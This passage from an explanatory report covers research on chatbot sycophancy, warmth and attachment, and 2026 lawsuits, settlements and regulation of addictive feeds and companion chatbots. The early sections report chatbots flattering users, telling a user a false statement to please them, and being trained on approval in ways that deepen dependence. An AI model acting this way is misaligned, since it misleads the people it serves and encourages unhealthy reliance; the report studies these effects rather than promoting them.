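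In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on ratings or return visits would therefore tend to reinforce the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise. Some people may also have good reasons to value such replies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions of ChatGPT, found that some users compared the chatbot's validation to an addiction, while others who were isolated or coping with trauma sought it as support.

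### Loneliness and attachment over four weeks

Dependence takes more than a single conversation to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the chatbot's mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

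People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more, as may happen with short videos. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's personality more directly. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the chatbot that ranged from cold to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one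 version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of them discussed personal matters and the other half discussed politics.

The researchers wanted to know whether "wanting" would persist as "liking" declined, as happens in some addictions. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

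Attachment, by contrast, increased. People's weekly ratings of how sad they felt when their conversations ended were 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose over the month, while their feeling that the chatbot understood them declined. People who had talked to a warm version were also more interested in future AI companionship, by nearly 6 points. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, about twice the rate in a separate group who had talked to one only once.

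Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most appealing level of warmth. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health, and people found them no more helpful than the cold ones.

This is the best evidence here that a chatbot can increase attachment without improving people's lives. But the study set how often people talked to the chatbot, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have used a warm one more than they wanted to. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and some sadness at an ending is normal. The study also classified 23% of people as liking their chatbot less while wanting it more. That means little by itself, because 25% would fall into this group if liking and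 wanting each went up or down at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person fell into the group. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

### How far the comparison with feeds holds

Chatbots and feeds are most alike in that both use a proxy for the user's benefit. Thumbs-up ratings, like viewing time, can rise while that benefit falls. Short tests make this problem worse. A company that compared Kirk's versions after one conversation would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm ones a month later. Similarly, Facebook's feed with fewer quality measures looked good after a month and bad after two years. But the proxy usually has less influence on a chatbot, because companies such as OpenAI combine it with rewards for correctness and safety.

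A chatbot's feedback loop is similar to a feed's but slower. A feed may update its model within minutes, while Meta released a new version of its social chatbot about once a month. A chatbot still adapts to each person without retraining, because it reads everything they write and may remember earlier conversations. The Meta study of personalisation suggests that this adaptation alone makes it more agreeable.

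In both cases the loop could also change what people want. Kirk's participants became more interested in AI companionship after a month with a warm chatbot, while a single conversation had no such effect a month later. If companies then trained on those people's preferences, the training would favour warmth more strongly. This resembles the theory that rankers change their users' tastes, but the trial covered only the effect on people. The researchers chose the chatbot's personality, so the trial isn't evidence that training on approval would find and exploit the effect.

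Variable reward is a weaker parallel between chatbots and feeds. A chatbot's replies vary, and asking for a different one is a little like refreshing a feed. But Chai raised retention by training its chatbot to give replies that users were less likely to ask to replace, so its users seem to have wanted a good reply the first time rather than another chance at one. None of the trials described here tested whether unpredictability itself keeps people talking.

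Novelty also seems to work differently in chatbots than in feeds. Much of what is new in a conversation has to come from the user instead of a vast supply of posts, and the chatbot's manner soon becomes familiar. This fits Kirk's finding that the warm versions became less appealing over time, although people came to like the cold ones more, so familiarity doesn't always reduce enjoyment. A company could add novelty with new characters or unrequested images, as Meta did, but how novelty alone affects use is unknown.

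The clearest difference is that a feed selects items and a chatbot generates them. A feed can show a misleading video only if someone has made it, but a chatbot can write a false statement for one person when it will please them most, as in the simulated booking. Nobody else sees that statement, whereas journalists and researchers can find a misleading post. Generation also makes some problems easier to fix, since a company can train its chatbot to give franker advice, as Anthropic did for relationship advice.

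The comparison with feeds is least convincing when someone has a task to finish. A person who asks how to fix a tap can stop when the tap works, but feeds and conversations about loneliness have no such stopping point. The same product often serves both purposes, so whether use ends naturally depends more on what the person wants than on the type of app. In Kirk's sample, a third of people had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 68% of those had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

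These studies also leave out lost time, the harm for which the evidence against feeds is strongest. They measured attachment, loneliness and willingness to return, but not how much longer people talked than they would have chosen in advance. Researchers could measure this by repeating the time-limit part of the *Digital Addiction* experiment with chatbots. If they gave a random half of the participants a chatbot trained on user approval, and the other half one trained without it, they could see how much of any unwanted use comes from the training.

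## Courts and regulators on addictive design, to December 2026

Most early legal disputes about social media were about users' posts, such as whether a platform should have removed a video about self-harm. In the United States these cases usually failed because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for families and states therefore began to challenge features the companies built themselves, including infinite scroll, notifications and the ranking of posts. European regulators have addressed the same features under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

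### What the companies had measured

Internal documents helped the new cases because they showed what staff had studied and when. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and US authorities thousands of pages, including surveys in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that reporters had picked out the worst results and that many struggling teenagers said the app helped them. Both sides relied on teenagers' own opinions of Instagram's effects on them, which can't establish cause.

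Internal TikTok documents became public in 2024 through lawsuits by US states. The states quoted staff discussing compulsive use and a time-limit prompt that had barely changed how long teenagers spent in the app. TikTok said the states had taken outdated documents out of context.

According to filings in a later case, Meta ran a study in 2020 that asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed, but the result is consistent with that of the better-designed election trial.

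According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, the 2026 trials also revealed a 2023 finding by Meta that Instagram's "Accounts You Might Follow" feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months. Of these recommendations, 22% led to a follow request. The example shows why lawyers like design claims. Meta's own software made the recommendations, so the complaint doesn't depend on anything a user posted, though it has little to do with compulsive scrolling.

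### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of the personal injury cases to reach a jury was brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, after a six-week trial and nearly nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google liable. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages, assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, and later added $3 million in punitive damages.

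The Los Angeles jury based its verdict on negligence and failure to warn, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability*. Both grounds concern how the companies behaved. Carolina Rossini, a technology law scholar, writes that the jury found the companies knew their apps' design or operation was, or was likely to be, dangerous for minors and did not adequately warn of it. News reports often describe the verdict as a finding that the apps have a design defect, which is a little different. In a strict design-defect claim, the maker of an unreasonably dangerous product, such as a car with bad brakes, is liable however careful it was.

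Meta and YouTube asked the judge for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict, as *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

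Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, which a court tries early so that both sides can judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much as she did, the total would be $12 billion. That outcome is unlikely, since plaintiffs differ and some would lose, but the potential liability helps explain what the companies did next.

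### Why the second trial never happened

Jury selection in the next Los Angeles case, which combined the claims of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, began in October 2026 (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Both said that heavy use of Snapchat and other apps had contributed to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled with them. Meta then settled with S.J. and, by 30 October, with K.D.B. (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*).

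Snap, the last remaining defendant, reached an agreement on 2 November, during jury selection. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) says the companies deny the allegations and point to the tools they offer parents. The settlement terms are secret, so we don't know what the claims were worth, and without a trial we can't know whether a second jury would have agreed with the first.

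Hundreds of school districts are suing in the federal courts, and there too, Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta had all settled the first district's case by May 2026. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expects the next trial, over schools in Tucson, in January 2027.

### New Mexico: deception and public nuisance

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 on a different legal theory. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were for children. It ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection law. For that claim, the state had to show that Meta had misled people, but not that Instagram had made any particular child ill.

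Judge Bryan Biedscheid then considered the state's second claim, that Meta had created a public nuisance. Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days* explains that states have used this doctrine against contaminated water, lead paint and opioid distribution. The usual remedy is abatement, a court order requiring the defendant to remove the harmful condition. On 6 August Biedscheid found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and made child sexual exploitation easier (Hendrix, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, 2026). He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million over five years, including $420 million for treating young people (Michigan Public, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

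The order also limits under-18s to 90 hours a month and requires warnings on the platforms. It covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

### Section 230, free speech and causation

Companies argue that claims about design are really claims about content. An endless scroll of blank pages would harm nobody, they say, so any injury must come from users' posts, and Section 230 shields companies from liability for those. Plaintiffs reply that a company could add stopping points or silence its notifications at night without removing or even reading any posts. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents of two boys who died in a car crash said the filter had encouraged reckless driving, and the court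 ruled that they were suing Snap as the maker of a product rather than as a publisher.

The reply works well for autoplay and infinite scroll. It is weaker for ranking, because ranking consists of choosing which posts people see. A plaintiff who says Instagram kept showing her diet videos is complaining about both the ranking and the videos, and the two are hard to separate.

Ranking also raises the free-speech objection. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of front-page stories, and platforms argue that it also protects how they rank a feed. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expression, but did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave, which would include a feed ranked purely by predicted engagement. Real feeds mix engagement with rules about quality and safety, so a court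 would have to decide how much editorial judgement is enough for First Amendment protection.

Users also have speech rights. Companies must work out who is a minor to apply limits for minors, and Lawfare argues that this means collecting information about every user, which threatens everyone's ability to use the internet anonymously. Supporters of age checks can answer that a law may restrict what data companies keep, though users cannot easily confirm that a company has complied.

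Causation is hardest to prove in the personal injury cases. The experiments on reduced use measured averages, which can't show what would have happened to one girl with an eating disorder if Instagram had not used infinite scroll. Defendants can usually point to another possible cause in a plaintiff's life. But a civil jury doesn't need certainty or a single cause. In California, it decides whether the company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and it can hear detailed evidence about one person that an experiment with 20,000 people wouldn't collect. The Los Angeles verdict is therefore a judgment about K.G.M. and doesn't settle the scientific dispute over whether social media is addictive.

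### Settlements that set the rules

On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled the largest case with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that the states had argued for penalties of up to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the deal still needed the judge's approval when Meta announced it. Texas settled separately for $1 billion. Meta denied wrongdoing.

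Under the settlement described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta guarantees $12 billion. It must also limit teenagers' daily and night-time use, hide like counts from them by default, prompt them to pause and offer them a chronological feed. An independent auditor will check compliance, but the public will see only summaries.

Meta will pay about $5 billion more and tighten its own limits if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals. Meta says the protections will work only if the other apps adopt them too. That claim serves Meta's interests, but some evidence supports it. People who left Instagram in the election trial spent all the time they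 saved on other apps.

TikTok settled with Alabama a month later. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) describes a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. Alabama will get a further $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's commitments weak compared with Meta's.

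She also objects more generally that the First Amendment would bar many of these rules if a legislature passed them, and that a private settlement lets officials get the same result while giving users, including children, no real chance to challenge it. A company may accept terms it thinks unconstitutional to end a dangerous lawsuit, so one campaigner quoted by Bansal and Hendrix goes too far in saying that Meta has conceded that law enforcers can regulate its design.

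The settlement barely changes how Meta ranks the feed. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* notes that the engagement-ranked feed stays on by default, and that Meta need only remind teenagers four times a year that they can switch. Some of Meta's optional safety tools had adoption rates below 2%, and parents supervised fewer than 1% of young American users' accounts, which suggests that few teenagers will switch. Infinite scroll also stays. The time limits apply by default but expire after five years, or up to ten if the other companies agree to stricter limits.

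### The European cases

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against the largest platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission says constant new content can put users on "autopilot" and weaken their self-control.

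The Commission has an easier case to make than an American plaintiff because it doesn't have to prove that TikTok harmed anyone in particular, only that the company failed to assess the risk properly or to take reasonable measures against it. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents.

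The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommender, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. None of the experiments on feeds removed infinite scroll, so the size of any benefit is a guess. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

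The Commission then issued more preliminary findings. In July it made a similar case against Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Two weeks later it found that TikTok let strangers see minors' accounts. On 6 November it objected that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok's feed recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

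This "rabbit hole" finding makes the argument partly about content again, because the same ranking would show a chess enthusiast more chess, and the Commission presumably doesn't object to that. Audits with automated accounts support the description of how the feed narrows, and Amnesty International found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in under an hour. The audits don't show how watching such a stream affects a real teenager.

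TikTok told the news service MLex that the November finding was "fundamentally inaccurate" (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides whether to fine it. Dittmer, who sides with Amnesty, thinks the process is too slow because regulators must prove non-compliance without having set clear standards first. She wants two forthcoming laws, the EU Kids Act and the Digital Fairness Act, to make companies prove that their designs are safe.

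### Comparing the remedies

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. Dittmer writes that most EU member states now favour some kind of ban for teenagers.

| Remedy | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month in New Mexico, two hours a day on TikTok in Alabama | The ranking, until the limit is reached |
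| Optional plain feed | Meta's and TikTok's settlements | Engagement ranking for everyone who doesn't switch |
| Plain feed by default | California and New York | Engagement ranking for adults, and for minors with consent |
| Age ban | Australia | The whole product for anyone old enough |
| Design duty | The Commission's proposals for TikTok | Whatever the regulator and company don't agree to change |

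A time limit mainly affects the heaviest users. New Mexico's works out at about three hours a day. On the Chinese platform in the bedtime experiment, the average user watched for 1.8 hours, so even Alabama's stricter limit would not affect that user. But McNeil (2026), in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, reports a Commission estimate that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. A two-hour limit would at least halve their time on the app, provided they can't evade or dismiss the limit.

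Default feed laws come closest to changing the ranking objective, but they also remove the benefits of ranking. In trials of date-ordered feeds, untrustworthy posts increased. An age ban avoids that trade-off by removing both the benefits and the harms, and it gives the company no reason to improve the product that teenagers can join at sixteen. A design duty could keep the ranking and change its weights, but a regulator would have to judge which version of a feed is safe, and there is little evidence to base that judgement on.

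### Rules for companion chatbots

The New Mexico order restricts Meta's AI chatbots as well as its feeds, but the multistate settlement doesn't cover the chatbots. Several governments have written separate rules for companion chatbots.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's law also requires a procedure for suicidal users, and a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human.

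These reminders probably do little about attachment. In the four-week British trial, attachment grew through conversations too short to have triggered a three-hour reminder.

An early version of the California bill would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The evidence for the part about unpredictable rewards was weak, but Chai's results gave better support to the part about encouraging use. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, also targets encouragement to keep using chatbots, but for minors. It covers techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, such as prompting a child to come back for companionship.

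China's internet regulator went further in draft rules it published in December 2025. Providers of humanlike chatbots would have to remind users to pause after two hours, watch for signs of dependence and step in when they find them. The draft would also bar companies from making it a design goal to replace people's social lives or induce dependence.

That provision targets the objective itself, but it would be difficult to enforce. A company that trains its chatbot on return visits can argue, as OpenAI has, that people return because the product is useful. To test that claim, a regulator would need to see which signals the company rewards and how heavily it weights them, and compare what the most frequent users do with what they say they want.
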